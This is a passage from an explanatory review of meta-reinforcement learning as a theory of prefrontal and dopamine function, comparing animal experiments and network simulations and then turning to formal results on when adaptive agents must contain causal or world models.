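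Wang and colleagues offered another explanation. They split their network into an actor and a critic and gave the actor the prediction error as an input, in place of the reward. The small reward was worth 1 and the large one 4. In some tests they subtracted 4 from the actor's input after a risky win, and in others they added 1 after a risky loss. The network's choices shifted in the same directions as the rats', although its weights were fixed. Dopamine might therefore both slowly adjust the connections and carry information about the latest reward into prefrontal activity.

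### What the fits leave open

Wang and colleagues looked for robust qualitative effects and did not tune the network to the animals' data. The lack of tuning counts in the theory's favour. But matching the direction of an effect is easier than matching its size, and several quite different models may do so.

Most of the simulations also used a single pool of units to represent several brain regions, although the results they reproduce come from different regions. Researchers found the signals for dividing choices between two targets in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and those for volatility in the anterior cingulate cortex, while the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, may represent latent states. Wang and colleagues regard modelling the division of labour between these regions as an important next step. Until the theory includes this division, it gives little basis for predicting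 what happens when an experimenter switches off a single region.

The theory may also not fully explain how people choose. *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* (Lee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) describes human choice as a combination of model-free and model-based control, and reviews evidence that the brain shifts between the two according to how uncertain each one's estimates are. Daw and colleagues' volunteers showed this mixture, but Wang and colleagues' two-step networks did not, so they had no second kind of control to shift to. A brain could have a separate model-free system alongside the prefrontal network, and Wang and colleagues leave open how to interpret the evidence for two systems. Lee and colleagues also stress that people can learn from a single observation, but this is less of a problem for the theory because some of the networks did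 the same in solving Harlow's problem.

Wang and colleagues made two predictions. If dopamine trains the prefrontal network, disrupting brief dopamine signals while an animal first learns a task such as the two-step task should hinder the development of model-based choice. If the dopamine system gets its values from the prefrontal network, inactivating the prefrontal cortex or the connected parts of the striatum should remove the model-based component from dopamine signals. They also suggested comparing activity patterns in the artificial network with those in animals performing the same tasks.

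### Blocking synaptic change in mice

Hattori and colleagues tested the division between slow synaptic learning and fast learning through activity. Their mice did the same task as their networks, licking a spout on the left or the right for water. The chance of a reward being loaded was 0.6 on the better side and 0.1 on the other, or 0.525 and 0.175. Over several weeks of daily sessions, the mice got better at following the recently rewarded side.

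To block synaptic change, the researchers used the protein paAIP2. Under blue light, it inhibits an enzyme that neurons need to strengthen their synapses, but it leaves already strengthened synapses as they are. Five mice had this protein in the orbitofrontal cortex and five littermates did not. The researchers switched on the light for three seconds after every choice, in 30 consecutive sessions. The two groups performed alike for the first five days. After that, the mice with blocked plasticity chose the better side less often and relied less on past rewards than their littermates.

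Another five mice learned the task with plasticity intact. Once these mice were experts, the researchers blocked plasticity in every other session and found no detectable change in performance or in the use of past rewards. So the mice needed this kind of plasticity to learn the task efficiently, but apparently not to follow the changes within a session.

The researchers then used light to silence the orbitofrontal cortex of six expert mice between choices, on about 13 per cent of trials. After silencing, the next choice hardly depended on past rewards. The mice fell back on a preference for one side that had little to do with recent events, rather than choosing at random. Five control mice given the same light showed no such change.

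These results fit the theory well, although the use of past rewards largely recovered on the trials after a silenced one. If orbitofrontal activity were the only memory of recent rewards, silencing it from one choice to the next should have erased that memory, much as resetting a hidden state does. Some other store must have survived, which could be activity elsewhere in the prefrontal network, as the theory allows, or synapses elsewhere. Hattori and colleagues suggest that other regions help to maintain and update values.

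The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that this form of orbitofrontal plasticity stores the values from trial to trial, but it doesn't exclude fast synaptic change in the striatum, where the standard account places it. The researchers also note that paAIP2 doesn't block some kinds of plasticity, including short-term changes in how much transmitter a neuron releases. They didn't test what trains the orbitofrontal synapses. It could be a reward prediction error, as in the theory, or an error in predicting what the animal will observe next.

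### Changing dopamine when the reward arrives

Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) focus on the second possibility in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*. They trained mice on a two-step task in which a left or right poke led to an upper or lower port. Each choice led to one of these ports on 80 per cent of trials (the common transition) and to the other on the rest. In some blocks one port gave water with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and in other blocks both gave it with probability 0.5. The main analysis covered 181,323 trials by 18 mice.

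After a reward, the mice tended to repeat their first choice if the transition had been common and to switch if it had been rare. After a miss, the transition made little difference. Neither a standard planner nor the latent-state rule shows this asymmetry. When the researchers adjusted both to respond less specifically to misses, both matched the mice so closely that the choices couldn't be used to tell the two models apart.

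Dopamine responses provided a better test. Under the latent-state rule, a reward at the upper port is evidence that the lower port is not the better one, but a planner that values each port separately makes no such inference. When the mice reached the lower port, their dopamine response was weaker if they had been rewarded at the upper port on the previous trial. So the response reflected an inference about which port was better. This rules out separate learning about the ports, but not a planner that computes its port values from the same inference.

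The researchers then controlled dopamine neurons with light. In seven mice, a brief burst of stimulation just after the first choice made the mice more likely to repeat that choice. The same burst at the moment of the outcome, when natural dopamine responses were largest, had no significant effect on the next choice. It didn't reinforce the first choice or act like a water reward, which would have made the mice favour the action that usually led to the port they had just visited. The data were about 20 times more probable if the stimulation had no effect than if it worked like a reward (a Bayes factor of 0.048). Inhibiting dopamine neurons in another seven mice didn't weaken the effect of rewards either. Both methods had worked in simpler control tasks.

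Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced these findings with a two-part model. A recurrent network, representing the frontal cortex, learns to predict the next observation from past observations and actions. A simpler network without recurrent connections, representing the basal ganglia (a group of structures that includes the striatum), takes the recurrent network's activity as input and learns values and actions from reward prediction errors. With all weights frozen, the recurrent network's activity tracked which port was better across trials, and the model's choices changed accordingly.

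Stimulation in this model changes the second network's weights, strengthening whatever action came just before it in the situation where the model took that action. A burst after a left poke makes the left poke more likely at the next choice, while a burst after a poke at the upper port strengthens only the habit of poking that port when it lights up, which doesn't affect the choice between left and right. The same mechanism could explain the behavior of Stopper and colleagues' rats, whose choice of lever was the last action before the outcome.

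The results support the prefrontal theory's main claim, because in trained mice rewards changed the next choice without any apparent help from dopamine. They don't support the further suggestion that dopamine carries information about the latest reward into prefrontal activity, at least in this task. But the theory doesn't depend on that suggestion. Wang and colleagues had said that any signal reliably linked to reward would serve, and the mice also heard a sound that indicated the outcome and then tasted the water.

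The experiment can't distinguish between the two models' accounts of how the recurrent network is trained, because the mice already knew the task when the researchers altered their dopamine. Disrupting dopamine during the first weeks of training would help tell them apart. On Wang and colleagues' theory, the recurrent network should then fail to learn to track the better port. In Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' model, the network could still learn this from prediction, as long as the mouse kept sampling the ports, and the disruption would impair only the values and actions.

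Prediction might also make learning faster, and Wang and colleagues' networks learn slowly. Each of their networks for the two-step task trained for a million trials. The mice trained for four to six weeks and completed about 350 trials per session once they knew the task. Even if they had worked at that rate from the start, six days a week for six weeks, they would have completed fewer than 13,000 trials. Mice do bring other experience to the task, as the theory assumes, but the simulations don't show that ordinary experience would make up the difference. The simulations also rely on backpropagation through time, and Hattori and colleagues, who trained their networks by the same kind of method, describe backpropagation as nonbiological.

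### A rule that overrides the latest reward

In the tasks so far, a reward is always evidence that the place that gave it is worth choosing again. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, trained rats on a task where this stops being true. The maze had three patches with two reward ports each, and the ports gave sweetened milk with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. For one to two weeks, these probabilities stayed the same for 60 trials at a time. Then the researchers introduced depletion, so that the chance of a reward in a patch kept falling as long as a rat went back and forth within it, and recovered only when the rat moved to another patch.

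On the first day with the new rule, rats typically stayed in a patch until it ran out. By days five to seven, they would instead leave the best patch to visit a poorer one briefly and then return, often even when the poorer patch had just rewarded them. The researchers fitted the choices with a model that included a depletion factor, where 1 means that the rat ignores depletion. The factor started close to 1 and fell to near its true value of 0.8.

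The researchers recorded from 70 to 500 neurons at once in the medial prefrontal cortex and used this activity to decode a "switch value", which compares the best alternative patch with the current one. The switch value rose as a rat used up a patch, and it predicted when the rat would leave. The researchers then measured it when the rat next entered that patch, before the rat found out whether the port would give a reward. Early in training, the switch value was moderately lower than when the rat had left. Late in training, it had dropped much further in three of the four rats, as if the patch had become attractive again.

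The response to rewards also changed. At first, a reward on entering a patch lowered the switch value, which favored staying. Later, the switch value rose after the same event, consistent with the coming depletion of the patch. Individual neurons encoded value about as strongly as before, so the main change was in how the population's activity evolved over time.

Sun and colleagues excluded a fifth rat because it had trained differently and the behavioural model fitted it poorly, which leaves a small sample. They also trained their decoder on values estimated by this model, although they left out the trials on which rats changed patches. The larger limit is that they recorded activity without manipulating it or measuring synapses. If the theory is right, prefrontal dynamics should change as an animal learns a new rule, but they would also change if the prefrontal network were trained by predicting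 observations or merely received values from elsewhere in the brain.

### Learning which computations to run

The networks described so far choose only actions that affect the outside world. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme to thinking. Its recurrent network can also choose "mental actions", such as recalling a memory or simulating an event. A mental action leaves the world unchanged and sends a query to a separate module, the information generator, whose answer arrives with the network's next input. The network trains on total reward minus a small penalty for each query, and its weights are then frozen.

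One task was a choice between two or three snacks. At each step the network could pay to inspect a snack and receive a noisy sample of its value, or make its choice. Suppose that beliefs about a snack's value follow a bell curve, with precision $\tau$ before any sample, and that each sample has precision $\kappa$. The best estimate after the $k$-th sample $x_k$ is

$$\mu_k=\mu_{k-1}+\frac{\kappa}{\tau+k\kappa}\left(x_k-\mu_{k-1}\right)$$

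If $\tau$ and $\kappa$ are equal, the first sample moves the estimate halfway to the sampled value, the second a third of the way, and the third a quarter. The researchers could decode the estimates and their precision almost perfectly from the hidden state, which changed less with each further sample. The network favoured options it had sampled less, as people do when looking at snacks, and with three options it soon stopped sampling the worst one.

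Chen and colleagues also compared the network with recordings from macaques choosing between two pictures. Activity in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex alternated between the value of the picture they would choose and the value of the other, as did the network's hidden state. Both alternated less when the chosen picture was more valuable and more when the rejected picture was more valuable. The first effect was about three times as large in the network as in the monkeys, and the second was about half as large. In a planning task, Chen and colleagues report, the network learned to explore the most promising path first, and its behaviour resembled patterns in people's eye movements.

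This design comes closer to a consulted outcome model than the earlier ones. If the information generator simulates what an action leads to, the network can query it and base its choice on the prediction. Reward training then teaches the network when to query. But the researchers built the generator, so the work doesn't show that reward training would also produce one. In the snack task, the generator supplies only values, not outcomes.

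### Whether the animals consult predicted outcomes

The decoded activity in Sun and colleagues' rats appears to anticipate rewards that have not yet arrived, but a simpler learner could produce the same reset. It could store one value for the first visit after entering a patch and lower values for the second and third. It could learn these values through ordinary model-free learning, because first visits yield more reward on average. On re-entering a patch, it would return to the higher value before any feedback, because its count of visits would have restarted. This learner would have to track its position in the cycle of depletion and recovery, but it wouldn't have to predict what moving to another patch would bring.

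The dopamine findings also concern the present state of the task, such as which side or port currently gives reward. Both the monkeys and the mice updated their valuation of a side or port using evidence from elsewhere, before getting new feedback from that side or port. This is good evidence that the animals made inferences, but not that they chose actions by predicting outcomes.

The recurrent network in Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' model learns to predict observations, but it makes each prediction only after the model has selected an action, and the model uses the prediction only to adjust the recurrent weights. Once the weights are frozen, the predictions have no effect. Yet the model reproduces the main effects seen in the mice, including the pattern of choices that researchers often take as a sign of planning. Each mouse had the same transitions in every session, so a fixed link from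 "the upper port is better" to "poke left" would have worked just as well as a prediction.

None of these animal experiments could include a devaluation test as designed, because each used only one kind of reward, such as water, juice or milk. Rats can pass that test in other tasks, so their brains sometimes use the expected outcome of an action. To test whether that ability is connected to fast prefrontal learning, an experimenter could have two ports deliver different foods, let a well-trained animal eat its fill of one, and record whether its prefrontal activity and first choice change before it gets any new feedback.

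## Which changes the network can absorb and which it cannot

An experimenter can change a task after training by feeding an animal until it no longer wants a food. There are several other ways to change the task for a network with frozen weights. The experimenter can give a new value to a quantity that varied during training, such as setting an arm's reward probability to 0.9 when training included only 0.25 and 0.75. The experimenter can also change something that stayed fixed throughout training, such as where each action leads in the two-step task, or reset the network's hidden state and bring back a task it has already solved.

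The usual test of meta-reinforcement learning covers only the mildest of these changes. In Hoppmann and Scholz's formalisation, researchers draw the test tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. Success on these "unseen" tasks is therefore weak evidence about how a network will handle a change in something that never varied in training.

### New odds, and a broken link between the arms

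Wang and colleagues trained and tested bandit agents on every combination of five task distributions. In four of them, the two arms' reward probabilities summed to 1. The better arm gave a reward with probability 0.9 in the easy version, 0.75 in the medium one and 0.6 in the hard one. In the uniform version, the first arm's probability could be anything between 0 and 1. In the fifth distribution, the arms' probabilities were independent.

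Agents trained on the easy or medium version also did well on the uniform version, which included many odds they had not seen in training. On the hard version, they did about as well as agents trained on it, or slightly better. Agents trained on the hard version did relatively poorly on the other three linked versions.

One might conclude that each agent had learned the particular odds of its own training. But a short calculation shows that the same rule is best in all four linked versions. Let $n$ be the number of results favouring the left arm minus the number favouring the right. If the better arm gives a reward with probability $q$, the odds that the left arm is better are

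$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{n}$$

The number in brackets is 9 in the easy version, 3 in the medium one and 1.5 in the hard one, so the same results justify different degrees of confidence. But in all three, and in the uniform version, the left arm is the better bet whenever $n$ is positive. The agent also doesn't need to explore, because a pull on one arm is just as informative as a pull on the other.

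An agent that has learned to follow the sign of $n$ therefore needs no adjustment when the odds change. Agents trained on the hard version probably transferred poorly because they hadn't fully learned this rule. The better arm earned only 0.2 more per pull in that version, compared with 0.8 in the easy one, so good choices were harder to distinguish from bad ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that these agents' inner learning was more constrained by prior knowledge, perhaps because the training problem was difficult.

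Breaking the link between the arms did more harm, whichever linked version an agent had trained on. Suppose the left arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the right arm with probability 0.9. An agent that follows $n$ and starts with two rewards on the left counts both as evidence against the right arm. Most further pulls on the left are also rewarded, so the agent will probably never try the right arm and learn that it is better.

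### What a reversal of the transitions would do

In the 2016 two-step task, the transition probabilities were the same in every training episode. The effect of reversing them is easy to calculate, although the following figures are a calculation and not an experimental result. Suppose place a gives a reward with probability 0.9 and place b with probability 0.1. The network has worked out that a is the better place, and it chooses A. Before the reversal it earns 0.70 rewards per trial. After the reversal, A leads to a only a quarter of the time, and the same choice earns

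$$0.25\times0.9+0.75\times0.1=0.30$$

Choosing at random would earn 0.50, so the network would be better off without its training.

The network's inputs include its last action and the place it reached, which is enough information to detect the reversal. But if the network follows the latent-state rule, it uses only the place and the reward. After the reversal, most of its trials end in b without a reward, and the rule counts each of these as evidence that a is the better place, not as evidence against choosing A. Nine out of ten results still favour a, as they did before, so the network still assigns a high probability to a being better and keeps choosing A. A trained network only approximates this rule, so it might recover to some extent.

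Recovery alone wouldn't identify a planner. An ordinary model-free learner would recover too, because the average reward for A falls to 0.30 and the average for B rises to 0.70. A planner whose outcome model never changes would keep choosing A, just like the latent-state rule. The choices after individual trials would be more informative:

| After choosing A, with the transitions reversed | Model-free learner leans towards | Planner with updated transitions leans towards | Latent-state rule leans towards |
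|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in b (now common) | A (stay) | A (stay) | B (switch) |
| Reward in a (now rare) | A (stay) | B (switch) | A (stay) |

### Why reversals make a fixed link insufficient

Akam and colleagues proposed making such reversals part of the task because they break the fixed link between a place and an action, so that a reward in state a is sometimes a reason to choose A and sometimes B. A planner that keeps updating its estimates of the transitions can use the same method after a reversal. A system with a fixed mapping needs latent states that combine information about where rewards have arrived and where each action has led.

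The same algebra as in the ordinary two-step task shows what has to be combined. Let $P$ be the probability that a is the better place and $T$ the probability that the transitions are in their original form. Action A then leads to a with probability $0.25+0.5T$, and the difference in expected reward between the two places is $0.8(2P-1)$, so

$$Q(A)-Q(B)=0.4\,(2P-1)(2T-1)$$

If $P$ and $T$ are both 1, the difference is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.4. If $T$ drops to 0, the difference becomes −0.4 and B is the right choice. Choosing the right action requires information about both which place is better and the transitions.

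Akam and colleagues write that reversals make a pure latent-state strategy much more complex. The strategy is still possible, though, because there are only four combinations of better place and transition pattern. A network that encountered reversals throughout a million training trials could learn the best action for each combination and choose without looking ahead. Reversals are therefore a stronger test when the network hasn't been trained on them.

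### Networks that trained with reversals

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, included reversals in training. Their agent consists of two recurrent networks that receive the same observations. The control network, with policy $\pi$, chooses the actions. The default network, with policy $\pi_0$, learns a simpler approximation of the control network's policy. Training maximises

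$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\lambda\left[L(\pi_0)+L(\pi|\pi_0)\right]$$

where $R$ is the total reward, $L(\pi_0)$ measures the complexity of the default policy, and $L(\pi|\pi_0)$ measures how far the control policy departs from it. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of these two costs. The control network therefore gains from departing from the default only when this brings enough extra reward.

In the researchers' two-step task, the transitions reversed occasionally, and a cue indicated each reversal. With carefully chosen settings, the control network showed the planner's pattern of choices and the default network showed the model-free one. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent's behaviour shifted away from the planner's pattern. But this division was unusual. Over much of the range of settings they tried, the choices were mixed, and either network could show a mainly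 planner-like, model-free or simply repetitive pattern.

Reward training can therefore produce planner-like choices even when a single link from place to action no longer works. But the agent had practised reversals, and the cue gave it the value of $T$ directly. It only had to infer which place was better, and a learned response to each combination of cue and place would have been enough to produce these choices. The experiment doesn't show how a network would respond to its first reversal.

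Another simulation in the same paper tested contingency degradation, in which an action that was once needed for a reward no longer is. The longer the agent had trained while the action was needed, the more slowly it gave the action up afterward. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to the default network, which had gradually copied the action into its own policy and so increased the penalty on the control network for doing anything else. The effect was weaker when they removed the default network. Longer training on an unchanging contingency can therefore make an agent slower to adapt when that contingency changes.

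### When an outcome changes its worth

An experimenter can't apply outcome devaluation to a bandit network as it stands, because a reward of 1 is the same input whichever arm it comes from. If the experimenter decides that rewards from the left arm no longer count but leaves the inputs unchanged, the network's choices can't reflect that decision. Giving the network zeros for the left arm would be new feedback, which the test has to avoid.

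A proper test therefore needs a different network, with some inputs that identify the outcome, such as chocolate or grain, and a way to learn what each outcome is currently worth without performing the action that leads to it.

The two-step network comes closer, because it observes which place it has reached, and a place can serve as the outcome. An experimenter could put the network directly into place a several times without reward, much like feeding a rat in its home cage, and then offer it the choice between A and B. Under the latent-state rule, the missing rewards would imply that b is probably the better place, so a network that follows the rule would choose B immediately. It would pass the test without predicting where B leads, because training had already linked "b is better" to "choose B".

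A network can pass the test for a reason that is less plausible for a rat. During outer learning, the network may have practised choosing after thousands of changes in what the foods are worth. A rat doesn't normally get that practice, and it learns which lever gives which food during the experiment. To rule out a ready-made link between a food's worth and a particular lever, an experimenter could reassign the foods to the levers in every episode. The network would then have to hold the current pairing in its hidden state and combine it with the current worth of each food. Reversed transitions require the same kind of combination.

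Even then, the choice of training tasks matters. If every food lost its worth during training, the network could have learned a response for each combination of pairing and worth. If no food ever did, training did not reward the network for using the inputs that indicate worth, and a failure would show little about whether it predicts outcomes. One compromise is to devalue most foods during training, keep a few always valuable, and devalue one of those few in the test.

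A navigation experiment by Moskovitz and colleagues shows how easily a network can learn to ignore such a signal. A cue indicated which of two locations was the current goal, and one location was the goal more often than the other. After training, the full agent went to whichever goal the cue indicated. When the researchers removed the control network, leaving only the default network, the agent always went to the more frequent goal. They also added a layer that showed which inputs the default network used, and found that it had learned to ignore the cue. If they had tested only the frequent goal, an agent that ignored the cue would have looked just as goal-directed as one that followed it.

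### Old tasks that return

When a task returns, the network faces something it has already solved, but a plain recurrent policy has to start again because the reset erased its hidden state. Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, added a second memory that survives the reset. At the end of each episode, the agent stores the content of its LSTM units together with a cue that identifies the task. When a similar cue appears later, it retrieves the stored content $c^{\text{ep}}_t$ and adds it to the usual update:

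$$c_t=f_t\circ c_{t-1}+i_t\circ\tilde{c}_t+r_t\circ c^{\text{ep}}_t$$

The new gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old content returns. The network can use this content directly because its weights already convert such content into choices. When the researchers supplied the retrieved content as an ordinary input instead, performance fell to chance.

In their first experiment, one of ten arms gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1. An episode lasted ten pulls, so a player who knew the best arm would average 9 rewards and one who chose at random would average 1.8. Each task had its own barcode, a string of ten binary digits, and returned ten times within a block of 100 episodes. The researchers shuffled the pairing of barcodes with arms during training so that the agent couldn't store it in its weights. The agent with the second memory earned far more than a plain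 recurrent agent, even one that received the barcode as an input.

A harder version replaced the barcodes with handwritten characters, and the agent saw a different drawing each time a character returned. With its weights frozen, the agent lost less reward on each new encounter with a character, whereas the plain agent didn't improve. In another version, each character belonged to one arm, and the arms appeared in new pairs that swapped sides from trial to trial. A retrieved memory then usually included information about an arm that was no longer there, but the agent still lost less reward as the characters became familiar.

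Ritter and colleagues also tested the agent in a small maze with 16 squares and a hidden goal. In the examples they show, the agent searched the maze on its first visit and took a shortest path on its second. To produce this path, the retrieved state only has to make the policy move in the right direction from each square, as it did at the end of the first visit. That requires some memory of the goal's location, but the agent can act like an animal that remembers where it wants to go without predicting where each move will lead.

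The last experiment was an episodic two-step task. The two places gave rewards with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which had a 10 per cent chance of swapping on every trial. In the second half of each block of 100 trials, the agent saw a barcode from an earlier trial before its first choice. If it then reached the same place as on that earlier trial, it received the same reward as before. If it reached the other place, the reward depended on that place's current probability.

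The researchers modeled the agent's choices as a mixture of four strategies: model-free and model-based learning from the previous trial, and model-free and model-based use of the recalled trial. The choices reflected both kinds of learning from the previous trial and, only on trials with a barcode, model-based use of the recalled trial. Vikbladh and colleagues had found the same combination in people.

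A simple rule could again produce the model-based part, with the agent choosing A if the recalled trial ended in a with a reward and B if it ended in a without one. This is the reward-as-cue rule applied to a recalled trial instead of the last one, and it works as long as A usually leads to a. The four fitted strategies also didn't include the latent-state rule, so the mixture might partly approximate that rule. The experiment is good evidence that the agent can retrieve what it learned earlier and use it at the right time, but weaker evidence that it plans with what it retrieves.

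### Unfamiliar kinds of task

Recurrent agents often did badly in early tests on less familiar tasks, and Alver and Precup list several examples. In 2018, Houthooft and colleagues reported that a recurrent agent trained to make a simulated ant run forwards couldn't make it run the other way. In 2020, Yu and colleagues found that such agents did poorly even in the simplest test of Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. In 2021, Jane Wang, King and colleagues tested a similar agent on Alchemy, a game whose hidden rules of chemistry change between episodes. The agent did about as well as a random policy unless it had received the identity of the task during training.

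Alver and Precup consider these failures unsurprising. In their view, an agent can't form a correct belief about a task outside its training, and Alchemy was too complex for the agent to learn how to form one at all. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the bandit agents did well at odds they hadn't been trained on. They needed no new behaviour, since the rule they had learned was still the best one, but the ant had to make movements that had brought it no reward in training. Even a network that correctly inferred the new direction might have been unable to make the ant run that way.

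They also expect recurrent agents to struggle when rewards are rare, because an agent without an immediate reward can't update its belief about the task. But an agent can update its belief without a reward, since an unrewarded visit to one part of a maze is evidence that the goal is somewhere else. The difficulty is remembering many such visits. In 2026, Najar and colleagues compared their agent, METTA, with two transformer-based agents in mazes where only the goal gave a reward. METTA took 195 steps on average to reach the goal or run out of time, compared with 373 and 427 for the others. One of the transformer agents covered exactly the same parts of the maze in consecutive episodes, while METTA's routes overlapped less.

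Results on Meta-World have improved too. Its ML10 and ML45 benchmarks train an agent on 10 or 45 families of robot-arm tasks and then test it on new families. Najar and colleagues report that METTA succeeded in more than half of its attempts on the new families and beat the methods they compared it with by up to about 40 percentage points. The older recurrent method RL² did much worse. These figures come from METTA's developers, who averaged them over five training runs and ran the competing methods with default settings, which may not have suited every method equally well.

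It is less clear how much of this success came from fast learning. In ML10 and ML45, the agent could see where the goal was, and on ML10 it did about as well without its inner memory updates. Its internal states also placed the new tasks near related training tasks. So the agent may have been reusing skills from slow training that happened to suit the new families, rather than learning how those families worked. Even in the pushing task where the updates did matter, the agent already knew how to push and only had to find out where the goal was.

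## When broad adaptation does imply a model of outcomes

A fixed rule linking a cue to an action can explain why a network copes with a change it has practised, or with one where its old rule is still the best available. This explanation becomes less plausible as the changes become more varied. Several researchers have tried to specify exactly how widely an agent must adapt before we can conclude that it has a model of its environment.

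### Agents defined by how they would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay that size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one, so stepping right gets the cheese with probability 0.70. These probabilities are the same as in Wang and colleagues' 2016 two-step task, with the steps in place of actions A and B and the squares in place of a and b.

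The definition suggests experiments in which the mouse's environment changes and the mouse can find out about the change, for instance by playing many rounds under the new conditions. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse should start stepping left. It should also step left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice now usually carries the mouse the wrong way. Kenton and colleagues add a check on why the mouse chose as it did. If the mouse's step no longer affects where it lands, a mouse that had stepped right to get the cheese would have no reason to consider the cheese's location, so its choice should stop depending on that location.

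Whether a trained network is an agent in this sense depends on what counts as the system. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. Likewise, they count a reinforcement learning policy together with its training process as an agent, but the frozen policy alone is in general not one, because it can't adapt.

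Recurrent policies complicate this because they can adapt through their hidden state while their weights are frozen. The mouse example doesn't require the mouse to store what it learned from earlier rounds in its synapses, so we can treat each trial as a round and ask which changes the network would respond to. The table gives the answers for a two-step network that follows the latent-state rule.

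| Change | With frozen weights | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The other place now gives more reward | Changes its choice | Changes its choice |
| The transitions reverse | Keeps its old choice | Changes its choice |
| Actions no longer affect the place reached | Still chooses according to the better place | Has no incentive to do so |

Inner learning alone lets this network adapt when the rewards move. But the network fails the check on the reason for its choice, because it would keep choosing A when a is better even if A no longer made a more likely. Only the network together with outer learning responds as an agent should in all three cases. Training with reversals, as in Moskovitz and colleagues' experiment, could let inner learning handle changed transitions too, but only because the task distribution would then include them.

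### Changes to the environment

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that chooses well under a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model. A causal model represents which variables affect which others and how strongly.

Suppose an agent bets each day on whether it will rain, and wins a point if it is right. It rains on 30 per cent of days, so the agent bets on dry weather. An experimenter now tells it about a change to the weather. With probability $m$ it will rain regardless, and otherwise the weather will take its usual course. The chance of rain is now

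$$m+0.3\,(1-m)$$

This passes one half when $m=2/7$, or about 0.29, so an agent that always makes the better bet has to switch at that point. Someone who varies $m$ and finds the switch can therefore work out, without looking inside the agent, that the usual chance of rain is 30 per cent.

Richens and Everitt apply the same method to whole networks of causes. They consider changes that set or shift a variable regardless of the other variables, and random mixtures of such changes. If an agent makes the best decision under all of these changes, its decisions are enough to recover the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects its payoff, except in a few finely balanced cases. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall.

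However, the proof assumes that the agent has a policy for each known change, so the agent doesn't have to discover from experience what has changed. The proof also excludes tasks in which the decision affects the payoff by changing the environment, unlike a bet on rain, which has no effect on the weather. Most tasks in reinforcement learning, including the two-step task, are therefore excluded.

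### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with actions that do affect the environment. The agent's goals vary while the environment stays fixed. The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent can get from any state to any other and always observes the current state.

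A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. The depth $n$ of a sequence of such goals is the number of sub-goals it contains. A composite goal consists of several alternative sequences, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot faced with a broken machine could either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare how likely each option is to succeed.

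The agent is a goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a_t|h_t;\psi)$, which receives a goal $\psi$ as well as the history $h_t$ (here the record of past states and actions, not a hidden state). The theorem requires it to be competent at every composite goal up to depth $n$:

$$P(\psi\text{ achieved}\,|\,\pi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\psi\text{ achieved}\,|\,\pi')$$

The agent can have any architecture and be trained in any way. With $\delta=0.1$, for instance, it achieves each goal at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent would.

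Let $p$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an estimate $\hat p$, computed from the agent's choices alone, satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p=0.75$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.14 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. An agent that often fails must still have good information about the transitions if its success rate on very deep goals stays within a fixed fraction of the best possible. But for a rare transition, an error of 0.05 could be larger than the probability itself, so an agent that can only handle goals of limited depth may have almost no information about rare events.

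### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

The proof is constructive, and we can follow it in the two-step task by imagining an agent that accepts goals. An experimenter wants to find out how often action A leads to place a, which is 75 per cent of the time. The experimenter offers the agent two ways to succeed:

- take A once, then make ten further attempts at A and arrive in a at most $k$ times
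- take B once, then make ten attempts at A and arrive in a more than $k$ times

The agent's first action shows which alternative it has chosen. After that, it cannot affect how often it reaches *a*, so its chance of success follows from the binomial distribution.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ arrivals | Chance of more than $k$ arrivals | Better opening action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.224 | 0.776 | B |
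| 7 | 0.474 | 0.526 | B |
| 8 | 0.756 | 0.244 | A |

As the experimenter raises $k$, an optimal agent switches from B to A at $k = 8$. Dividing by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.8. With 100 attempts, the agent would switch at $k = 75$, which gives 0.75. If A led to a only half the time, the agent would have switched at $k = 5$ in the ten-attempt version.

An imperfect agent's switching point can vary slightly. With $\delta=0.1$, the agent may also open with A at $k=7$, because 0.474 is just over 90 per cent of 0.526. It can't do so at 6 and must do so at 8, so the estimate is either 0.7 or 0.8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result yields the whole transition function. The agent needs to be competent only at the comparatively few goals that the procedure uses.

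The error bound is uninformative for goals of depth one, so Richens and colleagues separately analyzed agents that consider only the immediate result of their next action. They proved that the choices of even a perfect agent of this type give no information about the size of the transition probabilities. To reach a given state at the next step, the agent only needs to identify which of two actions, A or B, is more likely to lead there. It would choose A whether the two probabilities were 0.75 and 0.25 or 0.51 and 0.49.

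### Random choices, hidden states and uneven competence

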